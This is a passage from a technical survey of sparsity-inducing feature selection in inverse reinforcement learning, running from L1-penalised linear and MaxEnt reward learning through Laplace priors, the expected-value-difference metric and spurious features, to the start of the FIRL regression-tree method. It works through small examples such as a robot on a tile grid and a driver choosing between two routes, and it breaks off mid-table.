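# Sparsity-inducing feature selection in inverse reinforcement learning

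## Inferring rewards from demonstrations, and why few features are wanted

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring the reward function that an agent pursues from demonstrations of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Writing that rule can be hard. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of driving, which involves trading off following distance, speed, pedestrians, lane changes and other factors. Abbeel and Ng could drive well, but they did not believe they could write down how much weight to give each factor. Driving the car and recording the result is much easier than specifying those weights.

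Most IRL methods compute the reward from features, which are measurable properties of a state, or of a state and an action, such as the distance to the car ahead. A designer who does not know what the expert cares about tends to supply many features, most of them irrelevant. Sparsity-inducing methods push the inferred reward to depend on only a few. Since 2000, researchers have done this with penalties on the weights, learned logical rules, Gaussian processes and other means. Any such method can be judged by how much worse it imitates the expert than a neural-network reward would, and by whether the features it keeps are the ones the expert cared about.

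### Markov decision processes

The standard setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a starting state, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward r(s). A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less:

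V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ) ]

Suppose a robot moves on six floor tiles, arranged in two rows of three. It starts at the bottom left, and at each step it moves one tile or stays put. The top-right tile holds a charging pad, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot spends there. The other tiles give none. The shortest route takes three moves, so with γ = 0.9 the best policy has value 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + … = 7.29. A robot that waits one step before setting off gets 6.56.

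### The inverse problem and its many answers

In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward is unknown. A person steers the robot right, right and up, then leaves it on the pad, and an algorithm that knows the rest of the MDP has to find a reward that explains this. Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem in this form in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and characterised the set of all rewards under which a given policy is optimal.

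That set is always large. It contains the reward that is zero everywhere, because under a zero reward every policy is as good as every other, including the expert's. It contains the true reward doubled, or with a constant added. It also contains rewards that can lead to worse behavior. Suppose the inferred reward adds a penalty of 5 on the top-middle tile. The person never steered through that tile, so the demonstration remains optimal. But a robot that started at the top left would take four moves to avoid it instead of two, and would collect 6.56 of true reward instead of 8.1. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) likewise distinguish differences between rewards that never change the optimal policy, such as scale, from those that do change it, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached.

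### Linear rewards and feature expectations

One way to narrow the choice is to fix the form of the reward. A linear reward is a weighted sum of k features:

r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature along the paths it produces, on average:

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]

Because the weights are constant over time, they factor out of the sum, and the value of any policy is V(π) = w·μ(π). The policy affects this value only through the k entries of μ(π).

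Abbeel and Ng built their method on a consequence of this. If a learner finds a policy with the same feature expectations as the expert, then the two policies have the same value under every linear reward in those features, and so under the true one, whatever its weights. The learner never has to know them. An approximate match is enough for an approximate guarantee. If the two vectors of feature expectations lie within ε of each other, and the absolute weights sum to at most 1, then

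| w·μ(learner) − w·μ(expert) | ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(learner) − μ(expert)‖₂ ≤ ε

The result still holds when the reward is only roughly linear in the features, with an extra loss at most proportional to the linear approximation's largest error in any state.

This theorem is about imitation, and Abbeel and Ng said explicitly that their algorithm need not recover the expert's reward. The robot example shows how a learner can match the expert with the wrong reward. Suppose there are two features, φ₁ = 1 on a tile with a charging pad and φ₂ = 1 on a tile with a red floor, and the pad stands on the only red tile. The true weights are (1, 0), and the expert's feature expectations are (7.29, 7.29). A learner with weights (0, 1), which values only red floors, matches these expectations exactly.

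### The maximum-entropy model of the expert

Matching feature expectations does not determine a unique policy or reward, since many policies can share the same expectations and many rewards can lead to each policy. It also works poorly when people make mistakes, because a demonstration with a pointless detour may be optimal only for a trivial reward. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) addressed both problems in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by modelling the expert's behaviour as random. Among all distributions over paths that match the expert's feature expectations, they chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond the match. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so paths with equal reward are equally likely and paths with higher reward are exponentially more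 likely.

The form that later work on sparse rewards uses, and that Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011) adopt in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, consists of three equations:

Q(s, a) = r(s) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

P(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

Here V(s) is the value of state s. These are the usual Bellman equations, which define the value of a state by the values of the states that follow it, except that a "soft" maximum over actions, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, replaces the hard maximum. If one action has a Q that is 1 higher than another's, the expert takes it about 2.7 times as often; if the gap is 3, about 20 times. The modelled expert's choices are therefore close to random when the actions' Q values are similar and become nearly deterministic as the gaps grow.

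The zero reward loses its privileged place under this model. It makes all actions equally likely, so it gives the person steering the robot a one-in-five chance of each move they made, and a reward on the pad explains the same moves far better. The measure of "better" is the log likelihood of the demonstrations D:

log P(D | r) = Σᵢ Σₜ ( Q(sᵢₜ, aᵢₜ) − V(sᵢₜ) )

where i runs over the demonstrated paths and t over the steps in each.

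For linear rewards the gradient of this quantity is very simple, provided that each step's term carries the discount γᵗ. Substitute the first equation for Q, and the values of successive states cancel along the path. What remains, on average over demonstrations, is w·μ(expert) − V(s₀), with s₀ the starting state. The derivative of V(s₀) with respect to the weights is the vector of feature expectations of the model's own policy. Hence

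gradient = μ(expert) − μ(learner)

Gleave and Toyer give the full proof, which assumes enough demonstrations for their transitions to follow the true probabilities. The resulting algorithm starts with a guess at the weights and then loops. On each pass, it solves the soft equations backwards from the end of the task to get a policy and runs that policy forwards to get its feature expectations. It then raises the weight of every feature that the expert collects more of than the learner does and lowers the others. At the optimum, the learner's feature expectations match the expert's, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies. Most of the computing time goes to solving the whole MDP again on each pass.

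When actions have uncertain outcomes, the rule about whole paths, applied naively, treats luck as something the expert can choose. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a shortcut that leads half the time to a reward of 1 and half the time to a reward of −100, next to a slower route that always reaches the 1. The path rule gives the lucky shortcut only a fixed penalty of log 2, and with enough discounting it predicts that the expert will take the shortcut. The three equations above avoid this because they average over outcomes before comparing actions. This is the "causal" version of the principle, and it remains the standard way to choose among rewards that explain the same behaviour. For example, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses it for very large populations of interacting agents, with the same justification that many rewards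 fit the behaviour.

### Two meanings of "sparse"

In most of reinforcement learning, a sparse reward is zero in nearly every state, like the reward for winning a game of chess. A feature-sparse reward depends on few features, and the two properties are independent. A reward equal to minus the robot's distance from the pad is nonzero on five of the six tiles but depends on a single feature. A reward that is nonzero on only one tile in a million may depend on twenty features, if each feature represents a condition that has to hold there.

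The two meanings are easy to confuse because they coincide in some well-known experiments. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. Each region had a 10 per cent chance of carrying a reward, so about six of the 64 weights were nonzero. They called these rewards sparse, which was true in both senses only because each feature marked a single region.

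### Why few features?

People who want feature-sparse rewards usually give some mix of three reasons. All three are plausible, and experiments could refute any of them.

The first reason to want few features is that a person can read the resulting reward. Ziebart and colleagues fitted a linear reward to over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features for the type of road, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. They expressed the learned penalties in seconds and reported, for instance, that each additional road segment carried a penalty of 1.4 seconds in addition to its other penalties. Anyone who drives can judge whether such numbers are sensible, but nobody could do so for thousands of weights. However, a short list of the wrong features is just as easy to read, and is more likely to convince people than a long one.

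It is also said that a reward with few features needs fewer demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng proved that their method comes within ε of the expert's value, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of demonstrated paths m satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

With δ at 5 per cent, going from 64 features to 6 cuts this bound about fifteenfold. The size of the reduction depends heavily on the analysis, though. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the error in the individual feature expectations grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, and a bound proportional to log(2k/δ) falls by only 30 per cent over the same range. Both bounds give a number of demonstrations that is sufficient but may not be necessary. More importantly, k is the number of features that the designer supplies. An algorithm that starts with 64 features must use the same demonstrations to discover which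 six matter, and these bounds do not guarantee that it needs as few demonstrations as an algorithm given only those six.

The most ambitious claim is that a feature-sparse reward carries over to new environments. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a slight change in the environment, such as noisier movement, can make a learned policy useless while the reward behind it still applies. This is a reason to learn rewards rather than policies, but it has no bearing on how many features a reward should have. The argument for sparsity is that a reward which depends only on what the expert cared about will ignore whatever else changes. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presented the concise features their algorithm builds as a way to transfer a reward to new environments, and their supplementary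 videos show the learned policies on a stretch of simulated highway not used in training. The argument holds if the selected features are the ones the expert cared about. If they are not, a sparse reward may do worse in a new environment than one that spreads its weight over many features, some of them right.

### Scoring a learned reward

To test any of this, researchers need a score. Comparing the learned reward with the true one number by number does not work, as Arora and Doshi explain, because rescaled and shifted rewards produce the same behaviour. Counting the states in which two policies disagree is no better: a single wrong action in a crucial state can ruin the task. What is left is to compare values. The expected value difference (EVD), as Levine and colleagues define it in their 2011 paper, is

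EVD = V(optimal policy for the true reward) − V(optimal policy for the learned reward)

with both values computed under the true reward. Zero is a perfect score. Levine and colleagues use the optimal deterministic policy for each reward, even though their own model of the expert is random, so as not to penalise rival methods that do not share the model. Arora and Doshi describe nearly the same measure under the name of inverse learning error, and mention its main limitation: someone has to know the true reward. EVD is therefore a score for experiments in which the researchers chose the task, and it is unavailable in the applications where IRL would be most useful.

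A low EVD in the training environment shows that the learned reward leads to good behaviour there, but not that it uses the right features. The robot rewarded only for red floors has an EVD of zero on the original tiles. If the pad stays where it is but the top-left tile is painted red instead, the robot moves up once, stops on the red tile and never charges. Its true value is then 0 and its EVD is 7.29, the worst possible. More demonstrations on the original tiles would not have helped, because the two features have the same value on each of the six. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) all define the same reward there, and the likelihood depends only on the sum of the two weights. A preference for few features rules out (½, ½), which uses both, but leaves the right feature tied with the wrong one.

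Red floors are a distractor feature in this example, because the designer gives the algorithm this feature although the true reward does not depend on it. A distractor becomes a spurious feature once the learned reward gives it weight. Features seldom coincide this exactly in practice, but a strong correlation in the training environment has much the same effect when there are few demonstrations. Arora and Doshi note more generally that IRL is sensitive to the choice of features, which must cover the different things the expert cares about and distinguish between them.

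The transfer test therefore scores the learned reward in new environments that share the features but not the layout. Levine and colleagues learned each reward in one random environment, computed its EVD there and in four others, and repeated the procedure eight times. One task was a simulated three-lane highway, where the true reward favoured driving as fast as possible, but no faster than twice the speed of traffic within two car-lengths of a police vehicle. With discrete features, their method was only modestly better than earlier ones on the training highway but much better on the new highways.

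Levine and colleagues concluded that the earlier methods had learned a reasonable reward but had not expressed it in terms of the correct features. That is probably right in the sense they intended, but a bad transfer score can have another cause. The police rule depends on speed and proximity together, and a linear reward can give weight to only those two features and still be unable to express the rule. The test can show that something is wrong with the reward, but not whether the wrong features were selected or the reward combines them in the wrong way.

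A transfer test can only expose coincidences that the new environments break. If every charging pad in every layout stood on a red floor, the robot with the wrong reward would still score well every time.

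## 2000 to 2009: L1 penalties on linear rewards

The first published algorithm for inverse reinforcement learning already included a sparsity penalty. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised the rewards that make a given policy optimal, then needed a rule for choosing one. They preferred rewards that separate the expert's actions as clearly as possible from the alternatives and, among those, small rewards.

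### Ng and Russell's linear program

The program assumes n states, known transition probabilities and a complete policy, so the learner knows what the expert would do even in states the expert never visits. Number the actions separately in each state so that the expert's choice is always action 1. Let P₁ be the n-by-n matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's choices, Pₐ the matrix for another action a, and R the column of n rewards. The values of the states under the expert's policy satisfy V = R + γP₁V, and therefore

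V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹ R

The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better states on average, that is, when P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state. Substituting for V gives the optimality constraints:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every action a other than 1

These are linear inequalities in R, one for each state and each alternative action. Write F(i, a) for the row of (P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ that belongs to state i. Then F(i, a)·R is the margin by which the expert's action beats action a in that state, and the program is

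maximise Σᵢ minₐ F(i, a)·R − λ‖R‖₁

subject to F(i, a)·R ≥ 0 for all i and a, and |R(i)| ≤ Rmax for all i

The first term adds up, over all states, the margin between the expert's action and the next best one. The second is the L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. The minima in the first term and the absolute values in the second are not linear, so extra variables replace them. Each minimum becomes a variable tᵢ that may not exceed any of the margins in state i, and each |R(i)| becomes a variable uᵢ that may not be smaller than R(i) or −R(i). The result is a linear program, which standard software solves to a global optimum.

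According to Vaidyanath's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of Ng and Russell's paper, they also noted that λ has a critical value, λ₀, above which the reward is zero everywhere and below which it stays well away from zero. They considered a λ just below λ₀ the best choice because it gives the simplest reward that still explains something.

The jump at λ₀ occurs because doubling R doubles both the margins and the penalty. If any permitted reward has a positive score, a larger multiple of it has a higher score, so at least one state reaches Rmax in the best reward. If no reward has a positive score, the zero reward is best.

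A small case shows the stages before the jump. Suppose a robot can go from any of three rooms to any other in one step, or stay where it is, and the expert always goes to room 3 and stays there. The discounting cancels, and the margin over choosing room j is R(3) − R(j) in every room. The objective becomes

3 · ( R(3) − max(R(1), R(2)) ) − λ( |R(1)| + |R(2)| + |R(3)| )

Raising the reward in room 3 by one unit gains 3 and adds λ to the penalty. Lowering the rewards in rooms 1 and 2 by one unit each also gains 3 but adds 2λ to the penalty. So for λ below 1.5, the program puts Rmax in room 3 and −Rmax in the other two. Between 1.5 and 3, it puts Rmax in room 3 and zero in the others, and above 3 it sets all three rewards to zero. In this example, λ therefore affects only which rooms have nonzero rewards, all of which have magnitude Rmax.

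Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, gave a formula for a value of λ from which the reward is certain to be zero. Let J(R) be minus the sum of the margins, and ∂J(0) the set of its slopes (subgradients) at the zero reward. Then

λmax = min over z in ∂J(0) of maxᵢ |zᵢ|

which comes to 3 for the three rooms. In practice they find the largest useful λ by bisection, solving the program repeatedly and halving the interval each time.

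They also tested the program on a 16-by-16 grid in which a tenth of the moves went in a random direction. With λ = 2, it ran in 1.65 seconds and recovered a reward that had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one. The optimal policy for the recovered reward matched the expert's in 94 per cent of states. The constraints guarantee that the expert's policy is also optimal for that reward, so the mismatches in the other 6 per cent should come from ties between the expert's action and another, or from rounding in the solver. Rewards that produce a few such ties may have a smaller penalty.

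The constraints are also the program's weak point. The difficulties Cevher (2020) lists in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning* include a teacher who may make mistakes and a learner who usually has sampled paths instead of a full policy. An expert whose goals change is a worse problem. Zhu and colleagues simulated an agent that chases a reward around a 48-by-48 grid, with a new reward appearing elsewhere after each catch. No single reward explains the whole path, so the program can do no better than zero. They had to supply the times of the 48 changes by hand, cut the path at each one, and solve a separate program for each piece. This recovered the reward's location every time.

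### A penalty on states is not a penalty on features

Ng and Russell's penalty acts on the rewards of single states, so it favours rewards that are zero in most states rather than rewards that depend on few features. In a building of 1,000 rooms, 50 of which have charging pads, a reward for standing on a pad depends on one feature but is penalised in 50 states. An equal reward in a single room incurs a fiftieth of that penalty, even if it takes a combination of 20 features to pick that room out. Penalising states is equivalent to penalising features only if every state has its own feature. Sparsity over states also doesn't help with transfer, because a list of rewards for the rooms of one building can't be used in another building with different rooms.

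Ng and Russell also had a version for features, which writes the reward as a weighted sum, checks the optimality constraints on a sample of states, and counts each violation double instead of forbidding it. This version has no L1 term. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), it only bounds the size of the weights. If that bound applies to each weight separately, it does not favour setting any of them to zero, and a linear objective tends to push weights to their limits.

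A bound on the sum of the absolute weights works differently, because weight given to one feature is no longer available for another. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares reward classes with different bounds, over ten repetitions with between 10 and 10,000 demonstrated paths. Rewards from the L1-bounded class were much closer to the expert's. The researchers expected sparsity to be the reason, but only in their own setting. The rewards also improved when the learner ignored constraints that the expert had to obey, but the learned policy was still far from the expert's.

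### Komanduru and Honorio's guarantee

The penalty on states does have one advantage that Ng and Russell did not claim for it: it protects against errors in the transition probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the optimality constraints but changed the objective:

minimise ‖R‖₁ subject to F(i, a)·R ≥ 1 for all i and a

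This is a support vector machine (a classifier that separates points with a margin) that uses an L1 norm and has only one class of points. Requiring a margin of 1 rules out the zero reward, so there is no penalty weight λ to choose.

If the learner has only estimates of the transition probabilities, and each entry of F is off by at most ε, the true margins can fall short of the estimated ones by at most ε‖R‖₁. A small L1 norm therefore limits the effect of these errors, whether or not the reward is sparse. To bound the norm, Komanduru and Honorio assume that some reward with L1 norm 1 achieves a margin of at least β in every state against every alternative. The solution's norm is then at most 1/(β − ε), and the expert's policy remains optimal in the true environment whenever ε ≤ β/2.

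The number of samples m that makes the estimates this good, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

m ≥ 64/(αβ²) · ( ((d − 1)γ + 1) / (1 − γ)² )² · log(4nk/δ)

k is the number of actions, d is the largest number of states that any action can lead to from one state, and α is a lower bound on the probability of reaching each state from the start in a single step. If a state has two equally good actions, as the six-tile robot's starting tile does, β is zero and the theorem gives no guarantee.

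The sample complexity result guarantees only that the expert's policy is optimal under the learned reward. That reward may still differ from the true one, and its nonzero entries may be in the wrong states. The learner knows the expert's action in every state from the beginning, so it uses the samples only to learn about the environment.

In Komanduru and Honorio's experiments, on 30 random problems with five states and 30 with seven, their method recovered a valid reward almost every time once it had about as many samples as the theory requires. Ng and Russell's program and several later methods succeeded far less often. However, the test counts a trial as a failure if even one true margin is negative, which favours a method that requires a positive margin everywhere, and some of the other methods were designed for a different goal. The problems were also small. For five states and five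 actions, with β at 0.0032, the leading term d²/β² · log(nk) is about 8 million samples. This is with γ = 0.1, where the agent hardly looks ahead. Raising γ to 0.9 would multiply the full bound by about 70,000.

### Penalised feature weights under the MaxEnt model

To get a feature-sparse reward, the penalty has to act on the weights. The maximum-entropy (MaxEnt) model makes this easy, because it already defines a smooth score for every weight vector. Let L(w) be the discounted log likelihood of the demonstrations, averaged over demonstrated paths. The penalised problem is

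maximise L(w) − λ( |w₁| + … + |wₖ| )

For linear rewards L is concave, so every local optimum is a global one. Its slope in the direction of weight j is, as before, the gap in that feature's expectations:

gapⱼ = μⱼ(expert) − μⱼ(learner)

Consider a weight that is exactly zero. Raising it slightly changes L at the rate gapⱼ and costs λ, so the move pays only if gapⱼ > λ. Lowering it pays only if gapⱼ < −λ. A weight that is already positive costs λ per unit to raise and saves λ per unit when lowered, so it comes to rest where the two effects balance. At the optimum, then:

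- wⱼ = 0 requires |gapⱼ| ≤ λ
- wⱼ > 0 requires gapⱼ = λ
- wⱼ < 0 requires gapⱼ = −λ

A weight thus stays at zero as long as the gap in its feature expectation is smaller than λ once the other weights have been fitted. The weight on a feature the expert cares about can stay at zero because a correlated feature has already closed most of the gap.

The usual MaxEnt loop needs one extra step to find this optimum. All weights start at zero, so the learner acts at random. Each pass adds η · gapⱼ to weight j, where η is a small step size, then moves the weight towards zero by ηλ, setting it to zero if the move would carry it past zero.

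If λ is at least as large as the largest gap at the random starting policy, every weight stays at zero. This threshold corresponds to Ng and Russell's λ₀.

The optimality condition also limits how much imitation the penalty can cost. Without a penalty, the learner matches the expert's feature expectations exactly. With one, it may miss each of them by up to λ. If the true reward is linear in the features with weights w\*, the value of the learner's policy therefore differs from the expert's by at most

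| w\*·μ(expert) − w\*·μ(learner) | ≤ λ( |w₁\*| + … + |wₖ\*| )

plus whatever error comes from having few demonstrations. This holds even if the penalty has selected entirely the wrong features. But it applies only in the environment of the demonstrations and to the model's own randomised policy. It gives no protection once the layout changes.

### An example with two routes

Suppose a driver chooses between two routes every weekend and takes route A 80 per cent of the time. Route A saves one hour and passes two more viewpoints than route B, so the routes differ by (1, 2) in the two features. The MaxEnt model predicts that the driver takes route A with probability

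p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁ + 2w₂)))

The gaps are 1 · (0.8 − p) for hours saved and 2 · (0.8 − p) for viewpoints. With both weights at zero, p is 0.5, so the gaps are 0.3 and 0.6.

Let λ be 0.2. Both gaps exceed it at first, but the gap for viewpoints is larger. If only viewpoints have weight, the optimality condition 2 · (0.8 − p) = 0.2 gives p = 0.7, and w₂ = ½ log(0.7/0.3) = 0.424. The gap for hours is then 0.1, which is below λ, so w₁ = 0 satisfies its condition as well. The same calculation for other values of λ gives:

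| λ | Weight on hours saved | Weight on viewpoints | Predicted share of route A |
|---|---|---|---|
| just above 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.424 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.203 | 60% |
| 0.6 or more | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The penalty has selected one of the two features, but it has also shrunk that feature's weight, so the model predicts 70 per cent for a driver who chose route A 80 per cent of the time. A common remedy in statistics is to use the penalty only to choose features and then refit the chosen ones without it, which here restores the weight to 0.693 and the prediction to 80 per cent. The shrinkage does not affect a planner that simply takes the best route, because it picks A under any positive weight. A score like expected value difference, which uses optimal deterministic policies, would therefore show no loss until λ reached 0.6. With several features, however, the penalty can shrink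 some weights more than others and change the trade-offs between them.

Some shrinkage is useful when data are scarce. If the driver had taken route A on all ten trips, the unpenalised weights would grow without limit, because the likelihood keeps improving as p, the probability of route A, approaches 1. With λ = 0.2, p settles at 90 per cent.

If the time saved is measured in quarter-hours instead of hours, the routes differ by (4, 2), and the gap for time is now the larger one, although the driver has not changed. Setting 4 · (0.8 − p) = 0.2 gives p = 0.75 and a weight of 0.275 on time. The gap for viewpoints is 0.1, so their weight is zero. The change of unit therefore leads the learner to infer that the driver values only time saved, when it had previously inferred that the driver values only viewpoints.

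The trips provide no evidence for favouring time over scenery, or the reverse. In the original units, every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1.386 predicts 80 per cent, so the choice between them depends only on the size of the numbers. Researchers often divide each feature by its standard deviation to put them all on one scale. This removes the arbitrary units, but the scale then depends on which states the researchers collect. It also inflates features that rarely vary. Real demonstrations usually involve many different choices, some of which would distinguish the effect of time from that of scenery, and the units matter less as such evidence accumulates.

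### The same estimate from a Laplace prior

The penalty can also be read as a belief about the weights. The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially. For a single weight its density is

p(wⱼ) = 1/(2b) · exp(−|wⱼ|/b)

where b sets the width. By Bayes' rule, the log posterior probability of the weights is the log likelihood plus the log prior, up to a constant. With m demonstrations this is

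m · L(w) − (1/b)( |w₁| + … + |wₖ| ) + constant

Dividing by m turns this into the penalised problem, with λ = 1/(bm). The most probable weights under a Laplace prior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, are therefore the L1-penalised weights. For a fixed prior, λ should shrink as the amount of data grows. A prior with b = 0.5 gives λ = 0.2 after ten weekend trips and λ = 0.02 after a hundred, at which point the model predicts 79 per cent. By 2011, MaxEnt with a Laplace prior was a baseline for Gaussian-process rewards.

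In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced the Bayesian treatment of IRL, which computes a probability distribution over rewards. They suggested a uniform prior for a learner with no prior knowledge, a Gaussian or Laplace prior for problems where most states have negligible rewards, and a beta prior for planning tasks with a few high-reward goals. Like Ng and Russell's penalty, these priors apply to the rewards of states, and applying them to feature weights requires a change of variables. They also stated, without including a proof, that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known.

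Ramachandran and Amir, however, preferred the posterior mean to the MAP estimate, because the posterior often has several peaks and they thought the mean more representative. A Laplace prior, like any continuous distribution, gives zero probability to a weight of exactly zero, and exact zeros appear only at the peak of the posterior. The posterior mean averages over many weight vectors, so it is almost never sparse.

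In 2011, Choi and Kim's *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gave a different argument for using the posterior's peak (the MAP estimate) instead of its mean. The mean averages over all rewards, including ones inconsistent with the demonstrations, so it can be inconsistent with them too. In their example of five states in a row, the posterior mean made a wrong action optimal in the first state even though the prior was centred on the true reward. The MAP estimate avoided this error. Choi and Kim also showed that many earlier methods are MAP estimates under some prior. Plain MaxEnt corresponds to a uniform prior, which does not favour small weights.

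### What an L1 penalty cannot do

An L1 penalty may not select between features that always vary together in the demonstrations. For the robot whose charging pad stood on the only red tile, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) on pad and red floor all have the same penalty, because their absolute values sum to 1. The algorithm above, started from zero, would compute equal gaps for both features at every step and return equal weights, so it would not select either feature over the other. If the designer had coded red floors as 2 instead of 1, it would choose the red floor. In real demonstrations, such features usually differ in a few places. With little data, chance differences in those places can determine which feature is kept, a problem that later studies of spurious features have examined.

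Interactions are a separate difficulty, and more data does not help with them. Take a simplified form of the highway task's police rule, with the features "fast" and "near police", each 0 or 1, and a true reward of −1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Any linear reward in these two features satisfies

r(fast, near) + r(slow, far) = r(fast, far) + r(slow, near)

apart from a constant that cancels. For the true reward the left side is −1 and the right side is 0. No choice of weights can express the rule, and a penalty on the weights only narrows the choice further. The learner has to compromise, for instance by discouraging speed everywhere or by avoiding police cars even when driving slowly.

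The designer can get around this by supplying "fast and near police" as a third feature, which the L1 penalty may well select. But the designer must then either know the rule in advance or supply every combination that might matter. Thirty binary features have 435 pairs, 4,060 triples, and more than a billion combinations in all. The algorithm would need the expert's and the learner's expectations for every combination on each pass.

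## 2010: Building logical features with regression trees (FIRL)

A learner that can only put weights on features needs the designer to list every combination that might matter. Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) removed this requirement with FIRL (feature construction for inverse reinforcement learning). The designer supplies many atomic features (yes-or-no properties of a state), most of which may be irrelevant. The algorithm builds logical conjunctions of these features, such as "fast and near a police car", and returns these conjunctions with a reward.

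FIRL starts with no composite features and alternates between two steps. The optimisation step looks for a reward that explains the demonstrations, even if the current features cannot express it. The fitting step then builds a tree of yes-or-no tests that approximates this reward, and the leaves of the tree become the new features.

### The optimisation step

Linear methods fix the features and look for the reward that comes closest to explaining the expert. FIRL does the opposite: the reward must explain the expert, and it need only come close to what the features can express. During this step the reward is a free number R(s) for every state. The current features divide the states into groups, with all states in a single group at the start. If R̄(s) is the average reward in the group that contains s, the problem is

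minimise Σₛ ( R(s) − R̄(s) )²

subject to every demonstrated action being optimal under R

The sum is zero when the reward is constant within each group, which is exactly when the current features can express the reward. If the sum stays above zero, some group contains states that the learner must tell apart to explain the expert's behaviour.

The constraint is awkward because the value of an action depends on the best actions afterwards. One way to handle this is to treat the values V(s) as unknowns too. For a state s with demonstrated action a, the constraints are

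V(s) = R(s) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) ≥ R(s) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, b) V(s′) + ε for every other action b

where ε is a small positive margin that rules out the zero reward. States without a demonstration need only the inequality, with ε set to zero. Everything here is linear in R and V except the squares in the objective, so this is a quadratic program, and standard software can find its global optimum. In states without a demonstration the constraints stop V from being too low but not from being too high, so it is worth solving the MDP for the finished reward and checking the demonstrated actions again.

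Ng and Russell's linear program has much the same optimality constraints, but it penalizes every state with a nonzero reward. In FIRL, once "charging pad" is a feature, giving every pad the same reward adds no penalty.

### The fitting step

A regression tree predicts a number through a series of tests. Each internal node tests one atomic feature and sends the states that have it down one branch and the rest down the other. The tree-building procedure picks the test that leaves the least squared variation in R within the two branches, then repeats this inside each branch. A leaf predicts the average R of its states. The test results along the path to a leaf form a conjunction, such as "fast and not near police". The composite feature for that leaf is 1 in states that satisfy the conjunction and 0 elsewhere.

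If the splitting went on for long enough, every distinguishable state would have its own leaf, and the tree would just store R. FIRL looks for the smallest tree that is still consistent with the demonstrated behaviour, as Arora and Doshi describe the criterion. To decide whether to split a node, FIRL gives all the node's states their average reward and solves for the optimal policy. If the demonstrated actions are still optimal, it doesn't split the node. Two states with very different values of R can therefore share a leaf, while a tiny difference forces a split if the expert's choice depends on it. *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead describes this step as choosing a sub-tree that loses no significant accuracy in fitting R. That would be a worse rule, because much of the variation in R may have no effect on behaviour.

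The leaves then define the groups for the next optimisation step. More than one pass may be necessary because the first reward is computed without features. Suppose a building has two charging pads and the expert always uses the nearer one. The first optimisation may give the unused pad the same reward as bare floor, since nothing links it to the other pad. Once a leaf contains both pads, the next optimisation penalises differences between their rewards, so it will raise the unused pad's reward as far as the demonstrations allow. When the features can express a reward under which all the demonstrated actions are optimal, the objective is zero and cannot be improved further.

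The tests refer only to atomic features, so the finished tree assigns a reward to any state in any environment where those features are defined.

### One pass on a grid of four tiles

Suppose a robot on a two-by-two grid can move to any other tile or stay put at each step. The atomic features are "pad", "dry" and "red floor". The expert goes straight to the dry pad from every tile and stays there. As in the earlier three-room example, the discounting cancels, and the expert's choices are optimal if the dry pad has a higher reward than every other tile. Let the required difference be 1.

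With all four tiles in one group, the optimisation step spreads the rewards as little as it can while keeping that difference. Adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, so let the average be zero:

| Tile | Pad | Dry | Red floor | R after the optimisation step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry pad | yes | yes | no | 0.75 |
| Wet pad | yes | no | no | −0.25 |
| Dry floor | no | yes | no | −0.25 |
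| Wet floor | no | no | yes | −0.25 |

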